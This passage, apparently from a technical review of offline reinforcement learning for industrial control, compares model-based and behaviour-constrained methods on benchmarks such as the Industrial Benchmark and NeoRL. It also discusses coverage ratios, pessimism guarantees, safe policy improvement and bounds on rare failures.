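Here $u$ estimates the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $u$ is never below the true error and $\lambda = \gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, then the penalised return in the model is never above the true return on the plant. A controller with a high penalised return in the model will therefore do at least as well on the plant. At a discount factor of 0.97, an estimated error of 0.01 lowers the reward for that step by about a third of the maximum reward.

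Nobody has such a $u$ for a real plant. MOPO, the method that Yu and colleagues built on this result, instead uses the largest spread that any model in an ensemble predicts:

$$u(s,a) = \max_i \lVert\Sigma_i(s,a)\rVert_F$$

where $\Sigma_i$ describes the spread predicted by model $i$ and the norm condenses it into one number. The guarantee no longer holds, and engineers have to tune $\lambda$. MOPO then generates short rollouts from logged situations and trains a value-based method on the log and the rollouts together.

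*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the penalty in methods of this type as a measure of missing data, typically the disagreement between models. MOPO's original formula instead uses the spread a model predicts, which can be large simply because the plant is noisy. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that MOPO's inventors tried only this noise-based measure, and that later researchers compared it with other measures.

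MOReL, a method from the same year, does use disagreement. It allows a rollout to continue only while

$$\max_{i,j}\,\left[f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a)\right]^2 < \epsilon_{\text{stop}}$$

where $f_i$ is the prediction of model $i$. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in MOPO's softer rule, because a controller may pass through a few uncertain states on the way to a better region. If three uncertain steps cost 2 points each and lead to a gain of 20, MOPO accepts them, whereas MOReL may end the run at the first.

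Both methods can go beyond the logged data where the model seems reliable. Yu and colleagues consider this necessary because the log may not contain the best actions or the best operating conditions. However, it makes both methods dependent on the accuracy of the uncertainty estimate.

### Staying close to the old controller

A behaviour constraint doesn't need to know where the model is wrong. It assumes that the model is reliable near the logged behaviour and keeps the new controller there. MOOSE, developed at Siemens, trains a controller by gradients through long rollouts, much like the Recurrent Control Neural Network, but adds a penalty on actions that the old controller was unlikely to take:

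$$\max_\pi\ \sum_{t=0}^{H}\left[\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) - \left(a_t - \omega(s_t)\right)^2\right], \qquad a_t = \pi(s_t)$$

Here $\omega$ is an autoencoder trained on the logged actions. As in HOFLON, its reconstruction error grows as the controller departs from the log.

The method WSBC (weight space behaviour constraining) limits the controller's weights instead. Swazinna, Udluft and colleagues (2021), in *Behavior Constraining in Weight Space for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe it in three steps:

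1. Train four recurrent models of the plant, using 30 past steps and forecasts of 50 future steps.
2. Train a network with weights $\psi$ to imitate the logged actions.
3. Use a particle swarm to search for a controller of the same shape, with weights $\theta$, that has the best predicted return over 100 steps.

No weight may move further than a fixed distance $d$ from its value in the imitation:

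$$\max_\theta\ \tilde J(\pi_\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\theta_i - \psi_i| < d \ \text{ for every weight } i$$

WSBC also guards against errors in a single model. At each step of a rollout, it takes the lowest reward that any of the four models predicts and continues from that model's predicted state, which acts as a mild penalty on disagreement between the models. If three models predict a reward near −60 and the fourth predicts −80, the rollout uses −80 and continues from the fourth model's state.

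Limiting the weights limits the actions only indirectly, since small changes in many weights can add up to a large change in the output. In a test on one log, however, WSBC's actions stayed closer to the old controller's than those from a search with an explicit penalty on actions, and its predicted return was also better. Like TD3+BC, WSBC has trouble when operators responded to an upset in two opposite ways, because the imitation network learns an average that none of them tried.

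The distance $d$ is hard to choose. If it is too small, the new controller can't improve on the old one, and if it is too large, the search can exploit the model again. The right value depends on how accurate the model is outside the log, which nobody knows at that point. For a method called LION (2022), Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler therefore left the choice to the operator. The controller receives a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 as an extra input, and training uses many different values of it in the objective

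$$\lambda \times \text{predicted return} \;-\; (1-\lambda) \times \text{distance from the old behaviour}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the controller imitates the log, and at $\lambda = 1$ it relies completely on the model. The operator can start near 0, raise $\lambda$ gradually, and lower it again if results get worse. Each increase is a small experiment on the plant, but it changes only one parameter.

### The Siemens comparison of 2022

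Swazinna and colleagues tested both kinds of remedy on 16 logs from the Industrial Benchmark. Fifteen came from three controllers, each run with 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% random actions, and the sixteenth was entirely random. The "bad" controller moves all three steerings to 100, where rewards are extremely poor. The "mediocre" one moves them to 25, a fairly well-behaved point. The "optimised" one is a good controller found by an earlier learning method.

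The score reflects the risk that an engineer takes. Offline learning has no reliable way to tell when to stop training, so the researchers tested controllers from the last tenth of training, pooled the results of five runs, and reported the tenth percentile. About nine controllers in ten therefore did better than the reported score. These are the results for the mediocre controller, where values closer to zero are better:

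| Method | 0% random | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSBC | −71.1 | −68.5 | −68.9 | −243 | −62.9 | −63.8 |
| MOOSE | −83.3 | −76.6 | −75.0 | −71.1 | −69.7 | −64.1 |
| TD3+BC | −79.7 | −77.7 | −76.8 | −74.3 | −70.7 | −65.4 |
| BCQ | −105 | −77.1 | −71.2 | −78 | −125 | −68.6 |
| CQL | −88.9 | −80.5 | −80.8 | −79.5 | −79.1 | −66.4 |
| MOPO | −102 | −119 | −81.4 | −86.1 | −92.5 | −105 |
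| MOReL | −122 | −327 | −327 | −327 | −327 | −327 |

WSBC or MOOSE had the best result on 14 of the 16 logs. TD3+BC, BCQ and CQL, which learn action values without a plant model, generally came next. The two methods with uncertainty penalties were usually far behind, and MOReL scored −327, about what TD3+BC got by imitating the bad controller (−326). The scores are not on the same scale as the rewards per step in the 2017 comparison.

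The researchers developed WSBC, MOOSE and the benchmark themselves, so an independent repeat would be valuable. In their results table, WSBC scored −243 with 60% random actions, compared with −68.9 with fewer random actions and −62.9 with more. Neither of the two Siemens papers that report the −243 comments on it. One failed run may explain it, because each of the five runs supplies 20% of the results and can determine the tenth percentile alone. An engineer with only this log would have had no obvious reason to expect the failure.

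The exceptions on the other logs show that a behaviour constraint is a handicap when the logged controller is bad. On the log of the bad controller without random actions, MOPO scored best with −124, against −134 for WSBC and −311 for MOOSE. That controller performs much worse than random actions, so almost any departure from it is an improvement.

Reading WSBC's results across the columns gives an idea of what exploration would have been worth:

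| Old controller | 0% random | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | −134 | −118 | −103 | −84.9 | −70.0 |
| Mediocre | −71.1 | −68.5 | −68.9 | −243 | −62.9 |
| Optimised | −60.2 | −58.2 | −58.6 | −59.4 | −61.7 |

The all-random log gave −63.8, so replacing normal operation entirely with random actions would have improved the result by 7.3 points for a plant with the mediocre controller. Making one action in five random gained 2.6 points, about a third as much. Random actions made a very large difference with the bad controller. With the optimised controller, a few random actions helped slightly, but even the log without any gave a better result than the all-random log.

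Exploration helped most where the existing controller was worst. Many real plants run under controllers that engineers have tuned for years, so they are closer to the mediocre or optimised case. The table also leaves out the losses that random actions cause while they run.

### Why the uncertainty penalties failed

Swazinna and colleagues blame the uncertainty estimates. The models had to work with 180 input values and complicated noise, and the methods were not designed to separate noise from lack of data, as they would have needed to do here.

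MOPO's formula penalises predicted spread, so it penalises a noisy region even when the model predicts that region well. Suppose the models correctly predict a standard deviation of 10 for fatigue readings at a familiar setting, but wrongly predict 3 at an untried one. If both settings have the same predicted reward, MOPO prefers the untried one.

MOReL compares average predictions, so noise alone should not trigger its stopping rule. However, the models' predictions agreed too often, so rollouts regularly continued for hundreds of steps, much longer than any model of this benchmark can stay accurate. The value function then learned from the erroneous results. On every log with random actions, MOReL's controllers drove the steerings to the edge of their range, in most cases with no data from that region.

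Feng's experiments support both parts of this diagnosis. On data from a production line for worm gears, Feng replaced the logged machine settings with random ones and checked which signal gave them away. Disagreement between the models did, while the predicted spread did not separate them cleanly. When Feng also randomised the surrounding conditions, which took the inputs further from the log, the result was reversed. Feng therefore combined the two signals:

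$$r_p = \begin{cases} r - D\,|r| & \text{if } U \le U_{\max}\\ \text{a very low constant} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $D$ measures disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1, and $U$ is the average predicted spread. Ordinary noise no longer costs anything unless the spread exceeds a threshold, for example the largest value in a validation set. Feng compared the penalties on the Industrial Benchmark with the same learning algorithm:

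| Models and penalty | Random log | Cautious log |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | −247 | −216 |
| Generative networks, no penalty | −254 | −436 |
| Generative networks, disagreement limit as in MOReL | −258 | −344 |
| Generative networks, predicted spread as in MOPO | −239 | −223 |
| Generative networks, combined penalty | −207 | −201 |
| Networks that predict bell curves, combined penalty | −270 | −320 |

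The rows for the generative networks differ only in the penalty, so the gains on the cautious log come from better use of the uncertainty estimates. The last row shows that the type of model matters just as much. However, Feng's models received only the latest readings, without the load or any history, so the benchmark's delays looked like extra noise. This may have favoured a method designed to cope with noise.

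The combined penalty was also deployed on the worm-gear line, where Feng reports a 9% increase in the rate of gears that passed inspection. Operators had previously adjusted the four machine settings by experience. Such results from real factories are rare, but this problem is easier than turbine control because each gear is a separate decision, so errors cannot build up over a rollout.

Noise is probably only part of the explanation, because the algorithms in the Siemens comparison differed in more than the penalty. WSBC and MOOSE evaluate a controller on complete rollouts, while MOPO and MOReL use the model to generate data for a value function. The inflated values that Ni and colleagues saw with short rollouts may also have contributed to MOPO's poor results, but not to MOReL's, since its rollouts were long.

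The NeoRL results also point to more than one cause. On all nine of NeoRL's Industrial Benchmark logs, MOPO did worse than the old controller, and on eight it did worse than random actions. A plain search in a learned model, with no penalty, beat MOPO on all nine, although it also used a different learning algorithm. But MOPO also failed on logs from a simulated hopping robot whose physics has no noise. With medium-quality data from that robot, it scored between 16 and 180, compared with 1,530 for the old controller.

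Uncertainty penalties can work when they target the uncertainty that comes from missing data. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO to penalise only this uncertainty. It also trains the model on its own successive predictions, as was done with the Siemens recurrent networks, and reports success on real robots.

### Results on NeoRL and NeoRL-2

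Qin and colleagues designed NeoRL to resemble industrial data more closely than earlier benchmarks did, using limited logs from cautious controllers. Its 51 tasks cover robots, the Industrial Benchmark, share trading and energy storage in buildings. Plain imitation of the log was hard to beat. CQL beat it on 43 tasks, the model-based search with a behaviour constraint on 29, the same search without the constraint on 15, and MOPO on 13.

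The behaviour constraint improved the model-based search on 24 of the 27 robot logs, but on only four of the nine Industrial Benchmark logs. Even without the constraint, the search beat the old controller on seven of those nine. Exploitation of model errors is therefore not inevitable on an industrial task, although the researchers chose the settings behind these results by testing the controllers in the true simulator.

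NeoRL-2 (2025) adds difficulties that Gao and colleagues had met in practice, such as long delays, outside disturbances and logs from a single controller without random actions. One of its seven tasks is to regulate the flow from a 100-metre water pipe by moving a gate at the inlet. Another uses a log from a PID controller that positions two masses connected by springs. A third simulates a tokamak and provides only 2,000 training samples. A score of 100 corresponds to an expert controller, and Gao and colleagues count a task as solved at 95.

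None of the tested methods reached 95 on any task, and none improved on the log by five points on more than half of the tasks. The model-based methods were particularly unstable. On the water pipe, MOPO averaged −26 with a standard error of 93 over three runs.

Newer work has improved on this without using a plant model. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, let the training process set the strength of the behaviour constraint. Their method, ACPO, gives each logged action the weight

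$$w = \exp\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\alpha} + \frac{\lambda-\alpha}{\alpha}\log\beta(a\mid s)\right)$$

when it trains the controller. $A$ is how much better the action is than the controller's average in that state, $\beta(a\mid s)$ is how likely the old controller was to take it, and $\alpha$ is a constant. At $\lambda = 0$, a rare action counts as much as a common one with the same advantage. A very large $\lambda$ makes common actions dominate, so the controller mostly imitates. ACPO raises $\lambda$ when the new controller's actions become too unlikely under the old one, and lowers it when there is room to spare. Somebody still has to decide what "too unlikely" means.

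These are the scores on the three tasks closest to plant control, with the totals for all seven. COMBO is a model-based method that lowers the estimated value of simulated situations outside the log instead of measuring the model's uncertainty:

| Task | Log | TD3+BC | MOPO | COMBO | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water pipe | 69.3 | 82.0 | −26.3 | 55.5 | 95.2 |
| Two masses, PID log | 56.6 | 60.0 | 68.2 | 68.3 | 74.9 |
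| Tokamak | 48.8 | 54.6 | −11.6 | 55.5 | 61.8 |
| Total of all seven tasks | 426 | 449 | 93 | 369 | 512 |

ACPO narrowly passed the threshold for a solved task on the water pipe, and it scored at least nine points higher than the logged data on five of the seven tasks. On a running-robot task with safety limits, it scored 67, compared with 74 for the logged data, so an automatic constraint can still make a safe controller worse.

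It is unclear whether newer model-based methods would do as well on industrial tasks, because many studies don't include them. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) uses only NeoRL's three robots, as do Ni and colleagues. On those robots, Ni and colleagues' method averaged 64.7, while the best earlier method, *VIPO* (2025), which penalises inconsistent value estimates, averaged 73.3.

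Ni and colleagues also tested how much caution is useful by adding an uncertainty penalty to their own method. On the NeoRL robots, the average score fell to 61.5 with the weakest penalty and 42.5 with the strongest. But on one log from another benchmark, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. The best penalty strength varies between logs, and they could find it only by running the controllers.

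They illustrate the drawback of caution with a choice between two options. The log contains only the first, which succeeds half the time. A controller with a strong penalty always picks the first, even if the second would succeed every time. Their own controller briefly tries the second option once it is running, then keeps whichever works better. This approach loses a little when the second option is worse and gains a lot when it is better. On a plant, however, the brief trial would be a form of exploration.

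## What a fixed log can and cannot establish

An engineer who can't test a finished controller may still be able to rely on a proof that a method finds a good controller under certain conditions. Such proofs exist for methods with and without a plant model. Other proofs show that some reasonable-looking conditions are not enough.

### The coverage ratio

Most of these conditions concern coverage. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its (discounted) time that a controller $\pi$ would spend taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of log rows with that combination. The coverage ratio is

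$$C^\pi = \max_{s,a}\ \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

If a new controller would spend 10% of its time on a combination that makes up 0.1% of the log, the ratio is at least 100. A log of 100,000 rows then has only 100 rows on that combination. If the combination is missing from the log, the ratio is infinite.

*Full coverage* means that the ratio stays below some limit for every possible controller. The log would have to contain everything that any controller could cause, including dangerous situations, so logs of normal operation almost never qualify. *Single-policy coverage*, also called partial coverage, requires the ratio to stay below a limit for only one good controller, which is then the standard of comparison. A log in which operators sometimes ran the plant well may meet this condition.

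The ratio can't be calculated from the log alone, because $d^\pi$ depends on how the real plant behaves under a controller that has never run on it. Rollouts in a plant model can estimate the ratio, but they are least reliable in conditions on which the log has little data. Coverage is therefore usually assumed rather than verified.

With continuous measurements, the plain ratio is often infinite even for a good log, because the log never contains exactly the action that the new controller would choose. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, instead compare how wrong the candidate models are in the two sets of conditions:

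$$C^\dagger = \max_{P' \in \mathcal{M}}\ \frac{\text{mean squared error of } P' \text{ under the new controller}}{\text{mean squared error of } P' \text{ in the log}}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of candidate models, and the error is the total variation distance from the true plant.

For the heated plant from the section on operating logs, $C^\dagger$ is infinite with the original log, because the rival model has no error on that log but is badly wrong under other controllers. If the log includes test moves a tenth the size of the disturbances, $C^\dagger$ over linear models close to the true one is about 100 for the best controller, $u_t = -1.8y_t$. If the moves are 2% of the disturbances' size, it is about 2,500.

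### Choosing by the worst plausible value

*Pessimism* means rating each option by the lowest value that the data reasonably allow. Suppose operators tried action A 1,000 times with a mean reward of 0.70, and action B ten times with a mean reward of 0.85. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error for the mean of $N$ independent rewards:

$$\text{margin} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

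where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the true mean lies outside the margin. At $\delta = 0.05$ the results are:

| Action | Trials | Mean reward | Margin | Lowest plausible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.043 | 0.66 |
| B | 10 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| C | 0 | None | None | 0 |

The cautious choice is A. B may well be the better action, and it would become the cautious choice if its mean were the same after 50 trials. The log adds no information about C, so the engineer still knows only that its rewards lie between 0 and 1.

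When the margins hold, this choice loses at most twice the margin of the best action, because the chosen action has the highest lower limit and the best action's lower limit is at most two margins below its true value. If A is the best, the loss is at most 0.086. If B is the best, it could be as much as 0.86, so the bound guarantees little. The bound doesn't depend on how rarely operators tried the bad actions, but this matters a lot for a learner that simply picks the highest mean, because a bad action with one lucky trial can have the highest mean.

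Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend this to a sequence of $H$ decisions. Their method subtracts a margin $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ from the estimated action value at each step $h$. The resulting controller $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 2\left(\bar\Gamma_1 + \bar\Gamma_2 + \dots + \bar\Gamma_H\right)$$

where $J$ is the true return, $\pi^*$ the optimal controller and $\bar\Gamma_h$ the average margin at step $h$. The average is over the situations that the *optimal* controller would visit, so good data on those are enough. For plants whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

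The theorem has two conditions that are hard to meet on a plant. The first is that the margins must hold for all situations and actions at once, and nobody knows how to calculate such margins for a large neural network. The uncertainty penalties that failed on the Industrial Benchmark did not meet this condition. The second is that each logged outcome must depend only on the recorded situation and action, which is not the case when there is confounding or hidden wear.

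### The guarantee with a plant model

Uehara and Sun apply pessimism to whole models. Their method finds the model that fits the log best, keeps every candidate whose predictions on the log are close to it, and picks the controller with the best worst-case return across the remaining models. If the true plant is among the candidates, then with probability $1-\delta$

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{c}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C^\dagger \ln(c'|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

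for every comparison controller $\pi$ at the same time. Here $n$ is the number of log rows, $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of candidate models, $C^\dagger$ is the ratio for $\pi$, and $c$ and $c'$ are constants. Halving the bound takes four times the data, and a controller with twice the coverage ratio needs twice the data for the same bound.

On the original heating log, this method would keep both the true model and the rival. The two models agree only under the old rule, $u_t = -0.8y_t$, which halves the deviation at every step. Any other fixed multiple of $y_t$ makes the deviation shrink more slowly, or grow, in one of the two models, so the method would return the old controller.

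The candidates must include the true plant, which is a demanding assumption. If every candidate is linear and the real valve sticks, more data won't help. A very flexible class is more likely to contain the true plant, but it makes the logarithm in the bound larger. Searching for the worst model is also difficult. Uehara and Sun offer a Bayesian alternative that samples models from a probability distribution, but its guarantee holds only on average over the plants that the engineer considered possible beforehand.

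The theory also treats log rows as independent draws, so a million rows from a slow process may be worth only a few thousand.

### Copying the old controller where data are thin

Plant owners may care less about getting close to the optimum than about not doing worse than today, which is the aim of *safe policy improvement*. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) describes a version called SPIBB, which counts how often each combination of state and action occurs in the log. If the count is below a threshold $N_\wedge$, the new controller must take that action in that state with the same probability as the old one. It gives the remaining probability to the best of the actions whose counts reach the threshold.

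Suppose in some state the old controller holds a valve 70% of the time, opens it 25% and closes it 5%, and closing falls below the threshold. The new controller still closes the valve 5% of the time. The other 95% of the time, it either holds or opens the valve, always choosing the action with the higher estimated value.

With probability $1-\delta$, the new controller's return is at most $\zeta$ below the old one's, where

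$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \text{estimated improvement}$$

$V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. If the estimated improvement exceeds the first term, $\zeta$ is negative and the new controller is better with high probability.

Two measurements with ten bins each make 100 states. With three actions, $\gamma = 0.95$, $\delta = 0.05$ and an allowed loss of 10% of $V_{\max}$, the threshold is about 100 million occurrences of each state-action combination if the engineer can't count on any estimated improvement. At one row per second, a single combination would need more than three years of data.

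In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) reduce the required count by splitting each transition in the proof into a chain of steps with two outcomes each. The count then grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of the number itself, and in the example it would fall to roughly 20 million. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) further reduces the data needed by using known relationships between the plant's transition probabilities.

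In practice, people choose $N_\wedge$ by trial and give up the formal guarantee. SPIBB still works well on small problems. Laroche and colleagues repeated their tests 100,000 times with new random logs, and SPIBB beat the competing methods on average and in the worst 1% of runs. A variant that can also drop rarely tried actions did better in most cases, although it has no guarantee.

Later work with Siemens co-authors, *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022), showed that replacing the hard threshold with a gradual one does not give a provably safe method. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) had made that change and described the result as provably safe, but its proof assumed that uncertainty grows by less than a factor of $1/\gamma$ from one step to the next. If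 an action leads to one of $n$ states with equal probability, each state has only about $1/n$ of the data, and the uncertainty grows by a factor of at least $\sqrt{n}$. At $\gamma = 0.95$ the allowed factor is 1.05, so even two equally likely outcomes break the assumption.

Scholl and colleagues repaired the method and proved the new version safe, but found that its bounds become useful only with "huge amounts of data". A variant without a safety proof again performed best in their tests.

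The setting also differs greatly from most plants. Swazinna and colleagues point out that SPIBB needs discrete actions and a known old controller. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) removes the need for a known controller by estimating it from the log, which would be necessary with human operators. *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (2023) gives the controller a limited memory for cases where the measurements don't show the full state. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the theory to learned world models, but for a learner that keeps collecting new data. A recurrent plant model trained on a fixed log has no comparable guarantee.

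If the old controller follows a fixed rule, every alternative action has a count of zero in the log and zero probability under that controller, so SPIBB returns the old controller unchanged.

The word "safe" here refers only to the return. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) note that SPIBB assumes the old controller is safe and gives no bound on how often the new one reaches a dangerous state. They add a *shield*, which removes risky actions before the search. They use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate a range of plausible probabilities for each transition. They then find the worst-case chance of reaching a target without passing through an unsafe state, and forbid actions for which that chance is too low.

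On four small benchmarks, the shield usually prevented unsafe controllers and improved the worst results, particularly with little data. But the engineer has to list the unsafe states and know which transitions are possible; the log provides only the probabilities of those transitions.

### Why varied data may still not be enough

The classic proofs that fitted Q-iteration learns good action values require more than a large, varied log and a sufficiently flexible value network. They assume full coverage, *realizability* (the network can represent the correct action values) and *Bellman completeness* (if the network can represent some value function, it can also represent the result of applying one Bellman update to it). A larger network doesn't necessarily help. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) explains that a richer class of functions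 can violate completeness more severely, because there are more functions to update.

Without the stronger conditions, the number of rows needed can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) assume that the value of every policy is an exactly linear function of $d$ known features, and that the log covers all features equally well. Ordinary regression would then work for a single decision, but for $H$ decisions in a row they construct a plant on which any method needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ rows to estimate the value of even one given policy.

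With $d$ features, the example plant has $d/2$ ordinary states at each time step, plus one special state that never appears in the log. The special state's features combine those of the ordinary states, scaled so that its value is $\sqrt{d/2}$ times theirs. A policy that starts in the special state moves to the next step's special state each time, so this factor compounds. With 20 features and ten steps, a difference of 0.00001 in the mean reward logged at the last step determines whether the policy is worth 0 or 1. Those rewards are randomly +1 or −1, so detecting the difference takes about ten billion rows.

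The error does not explode if the policy stays close enough to the log. Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error for this case, which contains a product of one mismatch factor per step. Over 50 steps, a factor of 1.1 multiplies to about 117, and a factor of 2 to about $10^{15}$.

Learning from a log can be hard even when no reachable states are missing from it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a log that covers everything any controller can reach, with a ratio of at most 16. The learner has to consider only two candidate value functions, which include the correct one for every policy. Any method still needs at least on the order of $S^{1/3}$ rows for a plant with $S$ states, and $S$ can be arbitrarily large. The difficulty comes from *over-coverage*, meaning that the log also includes states that no controller can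 reach. These rows create misleading correlations, which the learner can't sort out because, with a huge number of states, it hardly ever sees the same one twice.

An operating log comes from controllers that really ran, so it can't contain unreachable states. Foster and colleagues have a second theorem for such data, in which the required number of rows is on the order of

$$\min\left\{\frac{S^{1/3}}{(\log S)^2},\ 2^{C/32},\ 2^{1/(1-\gamma)}\right\}$$

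with $C$ as the limit on the coverage ratio. At $C = 64$, the smallest value that the theorem allows, the middle term is only 4, so the theorem rules out very little. At $C = 640$ it is about a million.

Adding Bellman completeness does not solve the problem if the log covers only one good controller. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves this with a plant in which an early choice leads to one of two groups of states. Both groups have the same value under optimal control. The logged action achieves that value in one group, but in the other only one of two untried actions does. A learner can have the correct value for every state and still be unable to determine which early choice leads to the group where the logged action is optimal.

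Liu and colleagues therefore separate the error in estimating values from the difficulty of deciding well under the remaining uncertainty. The decision becomes manageable if, for instance, the best action is clearly better than the next best, or if the objective includes a penalty for departing from a reference controller. Such conditions, combined with Bellman completeness, give the first guarantee for conservative Q-learning with general value functions. This lends some theoretical support to the behaviour constraints that did well on the Industrial Benchmark, although those experiments did not test the theorem's conditions.

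These worst-case impossibility results show that difficult plants exist, but a typical distillation column is probably not one of them. In the constructions by Foster and by Liu, a state's description carries no information about how the state behaves. A real column behaves much the same at 336.1 K as at 336.2 K, and an engineer often knows which way a valve acts. Such knowledge can make learning possible, but it comes from outside the log. For most plants, the more immediate problem is too little coverage, and *A Tutorial* (2025) explains that without any coverage assumption, even strong conditions on the value functions are not enough.

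### Damage that has not happened yet

Average reward is a poor measure of rare damage. Suppose a trip carries a penalty of 1,000 points, and a new controller gains 0.5 points per step by saving fuel but raises the trip rate from 1 to 4 in 10,000 steps. The extra trips lower the average reward by 0.3 points per step, so the return still improves. A guarantee of a better return can therefore be correct even when trips become four times as frequent. The statistical safety that Bloor and colleagues describe has the same weakness.

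The log may contain no trips at all. If the trip probability at each step is $p$ and steps are independent, the chance of $N$ steps without a trip is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper 95% limit

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

known as the *rule of three*. After 10,000 steps without a trip, the old controller's rate is below about 3 in 10,000. To show that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million steps, or almost three years at one step every 30 seconds.

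The estimated probability of an event that is missing from the log should never be zero. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that an event with a probability of 0.5% per trial has about a 0.7% chance of not appearing in 1,000 trials. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine and reliability engineering, where many possible failures have never occurred and the usual estimate gives each a probability of zero.

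The limit also depends on the formula. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) presents a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality for tests with no failures. For 10,000 steps, it gives a limit of about 1.2%, which is about 40 times the limit from the rule of three.

Successive steps in a plant are unlikely to be independent. At 30 seconds per step, 10,000 steps last about 83 hours. If dangerous conditions typically develop and pass over an hour, the log is closer to 83 independent trials, and the limit is about 3.5% per hour.

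A log with no variation can also mislead a learner that calculates its safety margin from the scatter in the data. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) proves that the margin must stay above zero even if all observed costs are identical. Suppose the average cost must not exceed 0.1, and 50 readings in a row are 0.05. If a process has a slightly more than 5.3% chance of producing a reading of 1 each time, and otherwise produces 0.05, its average cost exceeds the limit, but it still has an almost 7% chance of producing those 50 readings.

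All of these limits apply to the old controller. A new one may take actions that the log doesn't contain, and 10,000 steps without a trip don't limit how often those actions cause one. A limit can carry over to the new controller only if the coverage ratio $C^\pi$ is known. If the chance of a trip depends only on the recorded situation and action, the new controller's trip rate is at most $C^\pi$ times the old one's. A ratio of 10 raises the limit from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. A ratio of 100 raises it to 3 in 100, which would be unacceptable on most plants, and an infinite ratio leaves no limit.

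### Which claims a log can support

The table assumes that the instruments recorded the data correctly.

| Claim | Support from the log | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| The old controller achieved a certain average reward in the logged period | Yes | The engineer can calculate it directly |
| The model predicts the plant well under the old controller | Yes, for the logged conditions | Held-out runs test this |
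| The old controller's trip rate is below 3 in 10,000 steps | Under an assumption | 10,000 independent steps without a trip, and an unchanged plant |
| A frequently tried action causes a higher reward than another | Under an assumption | Nothing unrecorded influenced both the action and the result |
| The new controller is at most slightly worse than the old one | Under an assumption | Very high counts wherever the two differ, and a fully recorded state |
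| The new controller is close to the best one that the log covers | Under an assumption | A limited coverage ratio, and either valid error margins or a set of models that includes the true plant |
| The new controller's trip rate is below a certain limit | Under an assumption | A known coverage ratio, and trips that depend only on the recorded situation and action |
| An action that nobody tried is good or harmless | No | Only outside knowledge, such as physics, can support this |
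| The new controller is the best possible | No | A better one may use actions or conditions missing from the log |
| The new controller will never cause damage | No | Even a long record without damage leaves a rate above zero possible |
| The plant will respond next year as it did in the log | No | Wear, repairs and new feedstock can change it |

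## Judging a controller before it runs

Training on a log usually produces more than one controller. In the gas turbine simulation of Duell and Udluft, the program saved a controller after every epoch (one round of training), which produced 62,500 controllers over 25 training runs of 2,500 epochs each. Trying each one on a real turbine for a day would take 171 years and would require the exploration that offline learning is supposed to avoid.

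Duell and Udluft could test all of the controllers because they had the simulator. Quality swung between good and poor from one epoch to the next, and training for longer did not make a poor controller less likely. An engineer who stopped at an arbitrary epoch could therefore have ended up with a poor one.

### Letting many controllers vote

One way round the choice is to run many controllers at once and combine their proposals at every step. With a few fixed actions, a majority vote does this. On the turbine, each controller proposes a change to pilot and a change to boost, and two proposals are almost never identical. Duell and Udluft therefore pick the proposal with the most others close to it. For $N$ controllers with proposals $a_1, \dots, a_N$, the density around proposal $i$ is

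$$d_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert a_i - a_j\rVert^2}{r^2}\right)$$

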